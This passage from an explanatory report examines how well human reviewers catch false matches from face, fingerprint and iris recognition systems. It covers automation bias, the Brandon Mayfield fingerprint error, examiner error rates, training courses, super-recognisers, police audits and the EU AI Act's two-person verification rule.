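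The improvement in overall accuracy says little about how well people catch false matches. In the first experiment, the machine was right on 82 of the 84 pairs, so its correct answers produced nearly all of the gain. When it wrongly labelled two different people "same", accuracy on that pair fell by about 15 points, against about 3 in the group without help. (Only two such pairs were in use, so the size of the fall is uncertain.)

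The gain would also be smaller in police work. Participants in these experiments saw some pairs labelled "same" and others labelled "different", and a correct "different" could stop them from accepting a false match. Police reviewers who see only candidates above a threshold never get that help, because the system has wrongly identified every false match they see as a match. Based on the figures from Howard and colleagues, a "same" label would lead reviewers to accept two more of every 100 true matches than they would without a label, and six more of every 100 false ones.

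The number of real errors that would get through is harder to estimate. Without seeing the algorithms' answers, the volunteers in the study by Edakoth and colleagues accepted 21% of the false matches in the highest score band. If a "same" label shifted their responses as far on the bell-curve scale as it shifted those of Howard's volunteers, they would accept about 27%. If the shift were as large as it was for Fysh and Bindemann's students when they were checking the labels, they would accept about 40%. Both estimates depend on the effect carrying over to different faces and to errors that real software makes.

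*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports two experiments in which people with more trust in automation gained more from the algorithm's help. The average participant still did worse than the algorithm alone, however trusting they were, but a relatively skilled group outperformed it. Choosing trusting reviewers would probably raise overall accuracy because they would overrule the software less often, but choosing skilled reviewers is more promising if the aim is to catch the software's errors.

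### Telling reviewers how accurate the software is

The masks study also tested a remedy in a second experiment, telling volunteers before they judged masked faces that the algorithm was right either 65% or 95% of the time. Both figures were fictitious. The difference in c between the two labels was 0.16 in the 65% group and 0.25 in the 95% group, well below the 0.45 in the earlier experiment. The researchers concluded that making reviewers aware of errors can reduce the bias.

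Their figures for false matches are less encouraging. With a "same" label, the two groups accepted 29% and 32% of them, about as often as in the earlier experiment (33%). Most of the apparent improvement came from pairs labelled "different", where volunteers paid less attention to the algorithm when it could have helped them, and accepted 24% and 21% of false matches instead of 13%.

In their study of design factors, Kokje and colleagues told 94 students that an algorithm was 95% accurate, that it was 70% accurate, or nothing about its accuracy. The algorithm was right about 93% of the time. The students' accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three conditions. Across all three, it was about 19 percentage points lower when the algorithm was wrong than when it was right.

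### Hiding the score or the verdict

Hiding the similarity score seems to achieve little while the reviewer can still see the verdict. Carragher and Hancock found no significant difference between people who saw only a verdict and people who also saw a score. Kokje and colleagues found that adding a score raised accuracy by about one point, but only because it helped when the algorithm was right. Mueller and colleagues showed some people a score instead of a verdict. These people were no more accurate overall, but their answers were less biased.

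This suggests that the verdict is the more important thing to hide, but that is difficult in a police search. If the software returns only faces above a threshold, the reviewer can infer that it judged every face on the screen a match. An agency could mix in faces that scored below the threshold so that reviewers couldn't make that assumption, but none of these experiments tested this.

### Judging before seeing the answer

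Another remedy is to make reviewers give their own answer before they see the software's. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 86 people and the real answers of Facenet, an openly available algorithm that was right on 92.5% of the face pairs. Each person judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with the algorithm's answer visible from the start. For another 40, they judged first, saw the algorithm's answer only if it disagreed with theirs, and could then change their minds.

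People who judged before seeing the algorithm's answer were 93.2% accurate in their final decisions, slightly better than the algorithm but not significantly better than when they saw its answer from the start. When they were initially right and the algorithm was wrong, they kept their own answer 84% of the time. But in 26% of the cases where the algorithm was wrong, they had already made the same mistake, so nothing prompted them to look again. Based on the published percentages, they ended up agreeing with about 38% of the algorithm's errors, compared with 28% when they saw its answer from the start.

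Asking people to reconsider seems to have led them to accept more of the algorithm's errors, since their first judgements shared only 26% of them. An agency could instead record the first judgement and send every disagreement with the algorithm to someone else. These percentages are rough because the algorithm was wrong on only nine of the 120 pairs. They also combine false matches with missed ones.

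Letting people decide when to see the system's answer didn't help either. In a separate experiment with 80 people, Kokje and colleagues hid the answer until participants asked for it, which they did for about 27% of pairs. Overall accuracy stayed the same. People tended to ask when unsure, and then followed the answer more often than when it was always on screen. When they didn't ask, they did better on the pairs the algorithm got wrong, but went without its help on the pairs it got right.

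### Shuffled lists and image-quality warnings

Shuffling a candidate list would hide the software's ranking from the reviewer. This has been recommended for faces, but none of these experiments tested it directly, and the main evidence that rank sways reviewers comes from fingerprint examiners. The passport study used shuffled lists but had no ranked lists for comparison. The experiments with labelled pairs also don't show how a name, an age or a criminal record beside a candidate's face would affect a reviewer.

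Shuffling also has a drawback. With good photographs, the British national algorithm put the right person first in almost every search for someone in the gallery. A reviewer with a shuffled list of 200 would have to look for that person, and examiners make more mistakes on longer lists. Shortening the list before shuffling it would be more practical.

Flagging low-quality images is also only a recommendation so far. The masks study gives a reason for it, because people who saw less of the face relied more on the algorithm without becoming less confident. A flag would warn them of a problem they apparently don't notice. London's match report already requires operators to confirm that they have considered image quality, and a trial could compare how many false matches they accept with and without that reminder.

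## Do fingerprint examiners catch the system's errors?

Fingerprint examiners also work from ranked candidate lists. Unlike most face reviewers, they are specialists who follow a written method and can decline to reach a conclusion. In two tests sponsored by the FBI, they made false identifications in about 0.1% to 0.2% of comparisons between different people's prints, but missed many true matches. Yet in 2004, three FBI examiners and an outside expert all matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to an innocent American lawyer.

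### How an examiner and a computer search for a fingerprint

A fingerprint left at a crime scene, called a latent print, is often faint, partial or smeared. The examiner marks its distinctive features, mostly points where a ridge ends or splits in two, and software searches a gallery of clear prints for similar arrangements. IAFIS, the FBI's system in 2004, returned a ranked list of up to 20 candidates from each database. Newer software may be able to search without an examiner's marks, according to Biometric Update, but an examiner still decides whether any candidate matches.

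Examiners follow ACE-V, which stands for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), by the US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the inspector general, describes the FBI's version. The examiner first studies the latent print alone and decides whether it has enough reliable detail to identify anyone. They then compare it with a candidate's print, ridge by ridge, and reach one of three conclusions: identification, exclusion or inconclusive. A second examiner must verify every identification, but verifying the other conclusions is generally optional.

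Two impressions of the same finger never look exactly alike, because skin stretches and fingers press or slide. The examiner therefore has to decide whether a difference comes from distortion or from another person's finger. The FBI sets no minimum number of matching features, and examiners need more of them when a print is less clear.

### Why a bigger database finds closer lookalikes

As with faces, a larger database is more likely to contain a close lookalike, and the search returns it even if the right person isn't there. The inspector general warned that such a search picks out the prints that an examiner could most easily mistake for a match. A suspect whom detectives found by other means is much less likely to have a confusingly similar print.

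Ken Smith, an examiner who spent 14 years on a board that investigated mistaken identifications, told the inspector general that he had seen 25 to 30 of them. All but one began with a computer search. Many correct identifications also begin that way, so this isn't an error rate. The problem may have grown since. The FBI Laboratory and the research organisation Noblis (2023) noted that the database had become larger and the algorithms better, so the wrong candidates near the top of a list might look much more like the latent print.

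### How four examiners identified the wrong man

Bombs on commuter trains killed almost 200 people in Madrid on 11 March 2004. Spanish police found a bag of detonators in a van and sent the FBI images of the fingerprints on the bag. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) reports the inspector general's investigation of what the FBI did next.

According to the inspector general's chronology, an examiner named Terry Green marked seven features on one of the prints and searched databases that covered more than 47 million people. A print from Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer who had been arrested once as a teenager, was fourth on one list of 20 candidates. Green decided that it matched and, following normal practice, didn't compare the remaining candidates.

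Mayfield's print did partly resemble the latent print. Green charted 15 matching features, and other FBI examiners later used ten of them to identify the man who had actually left the print, an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud. The other five had no counterpart on Daoud's finger. The inspector general concluded that Green had seen them in blurred parts of the latent print because he had seen them in Mayfield's. Green had also reinterpreted five of the seven features he marked before the search, which made them fit Mayfield's print better. His original reading was correct for four of those five.

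The upper left of the latent print didn't match Mayfield's finger at all, so Green attributed it to a separate touch. Michael Wieners, a unit chief, accepted this explanation, although he said the area gave him "heartburn from the get-go". Two colleagues who looked at the prints informally also noticed differences, but neither had time to study them properly.

John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience, was the formal verifier. He knew that Green had made an identification, and he confirmed it on 19 March. In April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. The FBI laboratory replied that it was "absolutely confident" before finding out why the Spanish police disagreed. By then the examiners had learned something they hadn't known when they made the identification, that Mayfield was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist. The inspector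 general thought this knowledge had probably made them less willing to reconsider.

The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. Kenneth Moses, a fingerprint expert appointed by the court, agreed with the match. Spain identified Daoud on 19 May, and Mayfield was released the next day, after two weeks in custody.

### Did knowing the first answer mislead the others?

A panel of outside experts convened by the FBI thought that knowing Green's conclusion had tainted the later checks. The inspector general found too little evidence to conclude that. Massey had waited for the original inked prints before deciding, and colleagues said he wouldn't let another examiner's opinion influence him, but he declined to be interviewed. Moses made the same mistake even though he had no reason to please the FBI.

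Moses's error confirms that the prints were confusing, but it doesn't show what an examiner who didn't know the FBI's answer would have decided. Moses was independent of the FBI but knew its conclusion, and he later described the point at which "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Wieners admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased his own review. He also said that he had never had to resolve a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications, so either the first examiners were extremely careful or the verifiers very rarely challenged a colleague.

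### What the FBI changed

The examiners hadn't broken any written rule. According to the inspector general's assessment of the laboratory's response, the FBI's standards were 11 pages long, vague and repetitive, and didn't address the backward reasoning that misled Green.

By 2011 the FBI had rewritten its rules for comparing fingerprints. Examiners had to record what they saw in the latent print before looking at any candidate's print. If they noticed another feature during the comparison, they had to mark it on a separate photograph, so that anyone reviewing the case could tell which features the candidate's print might have suggested. They could attribute a difference between the prints to distortion only if they had physical evidence of it.

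Supervisors now chose the verifier, who still knew the first examiner's conclusion. But when an examiner had identified only one print in a case, another examiner also had to check it without knowing the result. The inspector general had suggested mixing decoys into the verifications, but FBI staff found them slow and difficult to prepare. Instead, the laboratory sent some exclusions and inconclusive results for blind checks, so that the verifier couldn't assume the first examiner had found a match. Examiners told the inspector general that they couldn't guess the earlier answer. The laboratory said it had issued no report with a known fingerprint error since the Mayfield case, although this doesn't count undiscovered errors.

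### Moving the right print down the list

Some of the FBI's outside experts also blamed the computer for suggesting Mayfield. The inspector general disagreed, because Mayfield was only fourth on the list and most searches don't lead to an identification.

Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) tested whether a candidate's position on a list influences examiners. They gave 23 examiners 3,680 lists, each with 15 candidates, as part of their normal casework. Some lists included the right print, and the researchers varied its position.

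Examiners were more likely to miss the right print when it was lower on the list, and more likely to falsely identify a print near the top, even when the right one was further down. They also spent more time on whichever print came first, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. Fourth place out of 20 is still fairly high, so the inspector general may have dismissed the list's influence too quickly.

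Haste may explain some of the misses. Busey, Heise and colleagues tracked the gaze of 121 examiners in *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data* (2021). They found that examiners who missed an identification tended to spend less time on the comparison and look at fewer parts of the prints. An examiner who stops after finding a match, as Green did, doesn't look at the candidates lower on the list.

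### How often examiners are wrong

After the Mayfield case, an FBI committee called for a test of examiners' accuracy. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The pairs from different people were difficult and came from searches of a database of more than 58 million people.

The examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons, or about 0.1%, counting only latent prints they considered good enough for an identification. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of true matches, and 85% of the examiners did so at least once. In a background survey, 65% had said they weren't aware of ever having made this mistake since their training. Many laboratories don't verify exclusions, so an examiner may never find out. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint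 environment* points out that an offender missed this way may commit more crimes.

Five examiners made the six false identifications, and no two made the same one, so a second examiner who didn't know the first answer would probably have caught them. A second examiner was more likely to repeat a wrong exclusion. If wrong exclusions had been equally likely on every pair, two examiners would both have excluded 0.56% of true matches (0.075 × 0.075). The researchers estimated 0.85%, because examiners made this error more often on some pairs than on others.

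*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with candidates from the FBI's newer system. According to *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026), each of the 156 examiners was assigned 20 true matches and 80 false ones without being told the proportions.

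| Examiner's answer | Prints from the same finger | Prints from different people |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Latent print of no value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

The first study's rates leave out prints of no value. If the later study's rates leave them out too, the share of wrong exclusions rises to about 5%, still below the first study's 7.5%, and false identifications stay at about 0.2%. The researchers found no evidence that closer lookalikes had led to more false identifications.

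There were only about 23 false identifications, however, and one participant made most of them. Without that person, the rate would have been roughly 0.1% or less. Again, no two examiners made the same false identification, but 15% of the wrong exclusions were repeated by someone else.

These rates apply to a single comparison, and an examiner who checks a list of 20 wrong candidates has 20 chances to make a mistake. If each comparison carried a 0.2% risk of a false identification, about 4% of such lists would produce one before verification (1 − 0.998^20). The true figure is probably lower, because candidates further down the list are usually easier to reject. But the examiners knew they were taking a test and may have been more careful than usual.

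### Why fingerprint examiners do better than face reviewers

The examiners in the 2025 study identified 62.6% of true matches, close to the 67% that untrained volunteers accepted in the Department of Homeland Security's face experiment. But the volunteers also accepted 21% of the closest false matches, compared with 0.2% for the examiners.

The examiners were much more cautious than the volunteers. If every answer except "identification" counts as a rejection, their response bias (c) was about 1.3, compared with 0.18 for the volunteers. They were also much better at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.2 against 1.24. A reviewer with the volunteers' sensitivity who was cautious enough to accept only 0.2% of false matches would accept only about 5% of true ones.

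It is unclear how much of this advantage comes from training. Fingerprints may contain more reliable detail than photographs of faces, and neither fingerprint study included untrained people. Ulery and colleagues found no significant link between accuracy and length of experience, similar to the passport study's result. Certified examiners reached more conclusions than uncertified ones, but their accuracy did not differ significantly.

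The written method has a clearer benefit, because it separates what the examiner saw in the latent print from what a candidate's print suggested. London's face operators list the features that look alike only after choosing a candidate. Green found his five nonexistent features also after choosing a candidate. Face operators could instead describe the probe before seeing any candidates, though changes in lighting and expression might make the description less useful.

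Only a very long proficiency test can establish that a particular examiner rarely makes false identifications. The examiners in the 2011 study judged an average of 33 pairs from different people. An examiner who wrongly identified 1% of such pairs would have a 72% chance of making no false identifications in that test. With the 80 pairs in the later study, the chance would still be 45%. Tests are better at finding examiners who miss true matches, because those errors are much more common.

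Examiners also differ in how much evidence they require, so whether a latent print leads to a suspect depends partly on who examines it. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute some disagreements between examiners to individual thresholds for reaching a conclusion. In the 2011 study, the share of true matches on which an examiner reached any conclusion ranged from 15% to 64%, although part of that range was due to chance.

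### Human checks of iris matches

Much less is known about human review of iris matches. Criminals leave fingerprints at crime scenes but not iris images, so police laboratories have had little reason to develop a profession of iris examiners. There seems to be no comparable large test of whether specialists can catch the false matches an iris search produces, and the fingerprint results don't apply to irises because the features are quite different.

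In practice, a reviewer may compare the faces instead, which is why Aadhaar originally collected photographs. This may well expose a wrong iris match, but it depends on the reviewer's ability to compare strangers' faces.

Researchers could measure how well people review the irises themselves by copying the FBI's study design. They would search a very large iris database, take the highest-scoring pairs from different people, mix them with true matches and ask specialists and ordinary officers to judge each pair.

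## Does training make reviewers more accurate?

Fingerprint examiners train extensively before they qualify, but people who review face matches usually take a course that lasts between an hour and five days. When researchers tested four such courses, the short ones did not improve accuracy and a three-day course helped only with clear photographs. Teaching people to look at ears and skin marks has worked better. But people differ so much in their ability to compare faces that an agency may gain more from choosing its reviewers carefully than from training the ones it has.

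When agencies say "training", they can mean lessons in comparing faces, briefings on where the software goes wrong, or instruction in what officers may do with a match. Officers who know the rules on arrests may still be poor at comparing faces. Even reviewers who are good at comparing faces may treat a match as proof.

### What the courses teach

Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed the materials of eleven courses. Nine came from police, intelligence, passport and border agencies in Australia, Finland, the UK and the US, and two from a private biometrics company. Most last one day. All teach facial anatomy, tell trainees to compare faces one feature at a time, and include practice with feedback. Most also explain how lens, lighting and camera distance change a face's appearance. Many teach trainees to sort features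 into categories, such as round, square or diamond-shaped faces, although some of the same researchers had already found that sorting by face shape doesn't help.

Fewer than half of the courses mention that comparing strangers' faces is difficult, and only two give error rates. The researchers saw slides and online modules, so an instructor may have said more aloud. The omission is strange, given how many people overrate their own ability. An international working group, whose members include the FBI and the Metropolitan Police, publishes guidelines for these courses, but the guidelines cite no research showing that the recommended methods work. Weatherford and colleagues add that agencies release little about which staff take training or how often, and sometimes deliberately withhold it.

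### Testing four of the courses

Towler and colleagues then tested four of the eleven courses. Trainees judged pairs of faces before and after their course. A comparison group did the same, but their course was either on another subject, such as workplace safety, or face training already known to be useless.

| Course | Trainees | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, an hour each | 60 students | None on any of three tests |
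| Half-day class | 204 staff at an Australian government agency | None on any of three tests |
| Three-day class | 32 police officers and civilian staff in the UK | Small gain on clear photographs, none on casework images |

Small sample size is unlikely to explain why the short courses showed no effect. Depending on the test, the results were 5 to 111 times as likely if the course did nothing as if it improved accuracy.

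The staff in the half-day class had worked in face comparison for seven years on average, and about half had taken a course before. Those with no previous training didn't improve either. Yet 93% of the trainees believed the class had made them more accurate, against 31% of the comparison group. Towler and colleagues warn that a course like this could strengthen people's misplaced confidence in their judgement. If so, it may be worse than no course, because a reviewer who feels newly expert sees less reason to ask a colleague.

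The three-day class introduced police staff to the slow, feature-by-feature method that facial examiners use. Afterwards they scored 93% on a standard test of studio photographs taken on the same day, a small improvement. The police service also supplied a test that resembled its real work, pairing a clear picture, like a mugshot, with a CCTV still or a pixelated image. On that test the trainees scored 72%, and students without the training scored 71%. The method may need more detail than a poor image contains.

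It is also unclear whether the gain on good photographs lasts, because the trainees took the final tests the day after the course ended. The only earlier published evaluation of a professional course dates from the 1970s, when Woodhead, Baddeley and Simmonds tested a three-day class for police officers and found no benefit.

### Ears, moles and scars

Training that focuses on a few facial features has done better. *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training* (2022) describes how a team led by Alice Towler developed this training. The team asked facial examiners to rate how similar 11 features looked in pairs of faces, then worked out which ratings best predicted whether both showed the same person. The best predictors were the ratings of ears and of facial marks, such as scars, moles and freckles, which novices tended to undervalue. In a 2021 study, the team taught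 novices to compare those features, and the novices' accuracy rose by 6%. That was almost half of the examiners' advantage over novices, which implies that the whole advantage was a little over 12 points.

Reviewers can become more accurate overall without catching more false matches. *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy* (2018) reports an earlier experiment in which people rated the similarity of 11 features before deciding on each pair. They became better at recognising true matches but no better at rejecting false ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, an overall gain of 6 points could mean 6 points on both kinds of pair, or 12 points on true matches and none on false ones. The second result would help police find more culprits but wouldn't protect anyone from a wrongful arrest.

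The method also needs pictures that show the ears and the skin. Two custody photographs usually show both, but long hair or a hood can cover the ears, and a blurred CCTV still doesn't show moles. London's match report already covers ears and scars, so it would be easy to test whether operators accept fewer false matches when they compare those features first.

### Why years in the job don't help

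Towler and colleagues cite four studies of working reviewers, including the one with passport officers and candidate lists, and accuracy did not improve with experience in any of them. In another of the four, passport officers compared real people with photographs on identity documents. They accepted 14% of the fraudulent documents and rejected 6% of the valid ones.

The likely reason is that these staff rarely find out when they are wrong. Facial examiners, by contrast, work under senior colleagues who check their reasoning and tell them about their mistakes. Dowsett and Burton found that people who were bad at matching faces did better in later tests after judging pairs of faces with someone who was good at it.

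Feedback is therefore reasonable to recommend, but brief feedback isn't enough. All eleven courses in the review gave feedback, including the three that had no effect when tested. The mix of matching and mismatched pairs also matters, because feedback strengthens the low-prevalence effect when mismatches are rare. Weatherford and colleagues suggest that trainees practise with pairs of different people who look alike, and with many photographs of each person to learn how much one face can vary.

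An agency could supply the missing feedback during normal work by slipping in pairs whose answer it already knows and telling the reviewer the result. A force with 180 live operators wouldn't need many such pairs a week to learn which operators were struggling. Even so, *Face matching and metacognition* (2023) describes progress in research on training people to match faces as small.

### Examiners, super-recognisers and students take the same test

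Super-recognisers are people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, usually without any training. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared them with professionals and students on pairs of photographs chosen to be very difficult. The professionals included facial examiners and what the study calls facial reviewers, who are trained to make quicker, less rigorous comparisons. Everyone rated each pair on a seven-point scale.

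The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that someone gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen true match than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect performance gives 1. The last column of the table shows how many people in each group scored above the 95th percentile of students.

| Group | People | Median AUC | Above the 95th-percentile student |
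|---|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 53% |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 36% |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 17% |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | – |

Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, the typical examiner's AUC of 0.93 corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.1, and the typical student's AUC of 0.68 to about 0.7. With no bias toward either answer, the examiner would misjudge about 15% of these pairs and the student about 37%.

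Individual accuracy varied very widely around the medians. Each of the three groups of face specialists had at least one member who did worse than the median student, and at least one who made no errors. The differences between those three groups were not statistically significant. Job title is therefore some guide to the average accuracy of a group, but little guide to the accuracy of an individual reviewer.

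Of the four algorithms in the study, the one from 2015 scored 0.68 and the best one from 2017 scored 0.96. The 2017 score was higher than the median examiner's, though about a third of the examiners still did better. These algorithms are nearly a decade old, and current ones are much more accurate.

### Is it the training or the person?

Examiners are clearly better than students, but that doesn't prove that training made them better. They may have chosen the work, or been picked for it, because they were already good with faces. They may also try harder. In the 2018 study, the students also had to take the test in a single session, while everyone else had three months.

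The fingerprint examiners' results help to separate these explanations. These examiners had the same three months and were used to careful forensic comparison, but had no special training in faces. Their median was 0.08 above the students', about a third of the gap between students and facial examiners. Time, care and general forensic habits might therefore account for about a third of the facial examiners' lead over students, and training or talent with faces for the rest.

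An earlier result suggests a larger role for motivation. White and colleagues found that forensic specialists beat students on three face-matching tests. But as *Solving the Border Control Problem* (2016) points out, the specialists beat coworkers with no face-matching experience on only one of the three.

Examiners score higher, and two findings suggest that they have also learned to compare faces in a different way, which effort alone wouldn't explain. Turning a face upside down makes it much harder for most people to recognise, but it affects examiners less. Examiners' ratings of individual features are also a better guide to whether two pictures show the same person. The three-day police course produced neither change. Examiners' own training is longer and includes years of mentoring, so it may well work, but no one can infer that from the courses that ordinary reviewers take.

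### Fast and confident, or slow and careful

Super-recognisers can be as accurate as examiners without having had their training. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023) tested seven super-recognisers on two professional tasks. On difficult pairs, they scored 97%, compared with 90% for examiners and 82% for students. On candidate lists like those used in the passport office, they scored 76%, compared with 69% for examiners and 46% for students. Neither difference between super-recognisers and examiners was statistically significant, but with seven super-recognisers, only a large difference would have been significant.

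Forensic examiners and super-recognisers make different mistakes. Examiners work slowly, lean towards neither answer and are good at avoiding misidentifications. Super-recognisers are fast, but they lean towards "same person" and can be extremely confident when they are wrong. In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) found that examiners used all of a seven-point scale, while super-recognisers mostly chose the confident answers near the ends. Examiners also agreed with one another more. In both groups, the more confident individuals tended to be more accurate.

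According to *Selecting police super-recognisers* (2023), police super-recognisers were about as accurate as examiners overall, but far more accurate when they could see the faces for only two seconds. This suits them well to watching live alerts, where an operator has only a few seconds before a passer-by disappears. But their tendency to answer "same person" is a drawback in that job, because the software has already flagged the faces in every alert as a match. Retrospective searches don't have this time limit, so an examiner's caution suits them better.

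### The case for testing people before appointing them

Because individual passport staff ranged from 20% to 85% on candidate lists, an agency that picked from the top of that range could gain more than any of the tested courses provided. How much more depends on how well a recruitment test predicts performance in the job:

expected gain = r × i × s

Here r is the correlation between test scores and accuracy in the job, i is how many standard deviations above average the chosen people score on the test, and s is the standard deviation of accuracy in the job.

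If a force tests 100 officers and appoints the ten best, their average score will be about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Some of that lead will come from luck or a knack for that particular test, so their advantage at work will be smaller. *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* (2018) reports a correlation of 0.45 between two kinds of face-matching test. If test scores had the same correlation with accuracy on the job, and that accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points (an invented figure), the ten officers would be about 8 points more accurate than average. Adding a second type of test, with the same correlation to both the job and the first test, would raise the gain to about 9 points.

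So selection looks a little better than the training in ears and facial marks and far better than a half-day class, and a force could use both selection and training. But a single test is an unreliable way to find exceptional individuals. Of seven people with extraordinary face recognition ability described in the same review, three clearly beat ordinary people on one matching test and five did on another, but only two did on both. Bate, Portch and Mestry (2021), in *When two fields collide*, found that researchers don't define or identify super-recognisers consistently. A certificate that calls someone a super-recogniser may therefore mean very little unless it lists the tests they passed.

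The test should also report separate scores for true and false matches. A single total may favour people who accept nearly every true match but also too many false ones, as super-recognisers typically do. Selection works only where an agency has more candidates than posts. A police force can choose its dozen search operators this way, but not every constable who might act on a match.

### Telling reviewers what the software gets wrong

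In the experiments on labelled pairs, giving people accuracy figures for the software or a general warning about its errors did not help them reject more false matches. It also made little difference to their overall accuracy. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, the software's help raised accuracy by 7.4 points when people knew how reliable the software was and by 6.9 when they didn't.

This isn't very surprising, because an overall accuracy figure, such as 95%, doesn't help a reviewer decide which matches to doubt. More specific information could be more useful. For example, reviewers who knew that the British national algorithm falsely matches Black women far more often than white women could spend longer checking matches of Black women. Like a stern warning about wrongful arrests, though, this knowledge might make reviewers more cautious without making them more accurate. A force could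 check by giving the information to half of its operators and then testing all of them on the same mixture of true and false matches.

Some facts about the system would help people decide what to do after looking at the faces, even if they can't compare faces at all. An investigator who knows that a search without a threshold always returns somebody won't give weight to the mere fact that it returned a suspect. One who knows that a threshold can't separate identical twins will ask whether the suspect has a twin.

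### Whether police staff get the training

Rules on how to use a match are much easier to teach than face comparison, and a short written test can show whether someone has learned them. Even so, police inspectors found in 2026 that some British investigators didn't know a match was only a lead.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, has been auditing police use of face recognition. ICO (2025) announced the first audit, of the South Wales and Gwent forces, which would cover staff training among other subjects. After auditing Essex and Leicestershire, the ICO reported "opportunities to strengthen staff training" and said that forces must fully understand the systems they rely on (*Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026). It also told Leicestershire to make sure that its data protection and privacy staff had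 technical training, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. These staff would have to notice if a supplier's accuracy claims didn't hold for the force's own searches.

In August 2026 the ICO published its findings from five police forces. *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* (Local Government Lawyer) reports that the ICO made 107 recommendations and the forces accepted all of them at least in part. Training, senior oversight and staff's understanding of their own roles were among the areas that needed improvement. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* (Muncaster, 2026) adds that compliance was better for live use than for retrospective searches, and that a growing number of forces are starting live use with no experience of it in public places.

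These audits check compliance with data protection law and don't test how accurately operators compare faces. A force could pass them by sending every operator on a half-day class like the one that left 204 Australian staff no more accurate than before. The public may expect more. In the ICO's research, 35% of people named proper officer training as a top factor in regulating police use of the technology, second only to accuracy (53%).

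The Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies for Congress, examined seven law enforcement agencies in *Facial Recognition Services* (2023). All seven had started using commercial or other outside search services without requiring staff to take any training in face recognition. The agencies that had figures reported about 60,000 searches made while no training was required. By April 2023, only two of the seven had introduced a requirement.

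## Does a second reviewer help, and when should human and machine judgements be combined?

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require two people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. Two reviewers who must both agree accept fewer false matches than one, but they also reject more true ones, and adding the second reviewer helps much less if both tend to make the same mistakes. Averaging the reviewers' ratings, with each other's or with the software's score, can reduce both kinds of error. But averaging works only when the two sources are about equally accurate, and it may mean that the human reviewer no longer makes the final decision.

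### What the EU rule requires

Article 14(5) of the Act, in the current text given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, forbids an organisation to act on a remote biometric identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, such as when a stadium checks its visitors against a list of banned people.

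Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from the requirement only where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The Act doesn't bind British police, although the two-officer check at British ports is similar to what it requires.

According to the Act's recitals, which explain its articles, the rule exists because an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person concerned. The recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* says that the two people may come from different organisations and that one of them may be the operator. Automatic log entries can be enough to record their checks. An organisation that already has an operator may therefore need only one more person. Neither text explains what "separately" means. The word presumably rules out a single joint decision, but it doesn't expressly require hiding the first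 reviewer's answer from the second.

The rule was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics among the fields for which the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027. Under the amending law, published on EUR-Lex, a system already in use by that date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private company could therefore keep running an older system without a second reviewer as long as it did not significantly change the design.

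### When both reviewers must accept

In the Department of Homeland Security's experiment, untrained volunteers accepted 21% of the closest false matches and 67% of true ones. Suppose two such reviewers check every match, and the agency acts only if both accept it. If each accepts a share p of matches of one kind, and r is the correlation between their answers, then

P(both accept) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

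When r is 0, the reviewers are independent, and both accept 0.21 × 0.21, or 4.4%, of false matches. When r is 1, they always agree and the second reviewer makes no difference. When r is 0.5, both accept about 12.7%. The table also shows two other rules for independent reviewers.

| Rule | False matches accepted | True matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 21% | 67% |
| Both of two, independent | 4.4% | 45% |
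| Both of two, correlation 0.5 | 12.7% | 56% |
| Either of two, independent | 38% | 89% |
| At least two of three, independent | 11% | 75% |

If two reviewers' answers are independent, the second removes about four-fifths of the false matches that the first would accept, but only about two-fifths if their answers correlate at 0.5. In both cases, the agency also loses some true matches that the first reviewer accepted.

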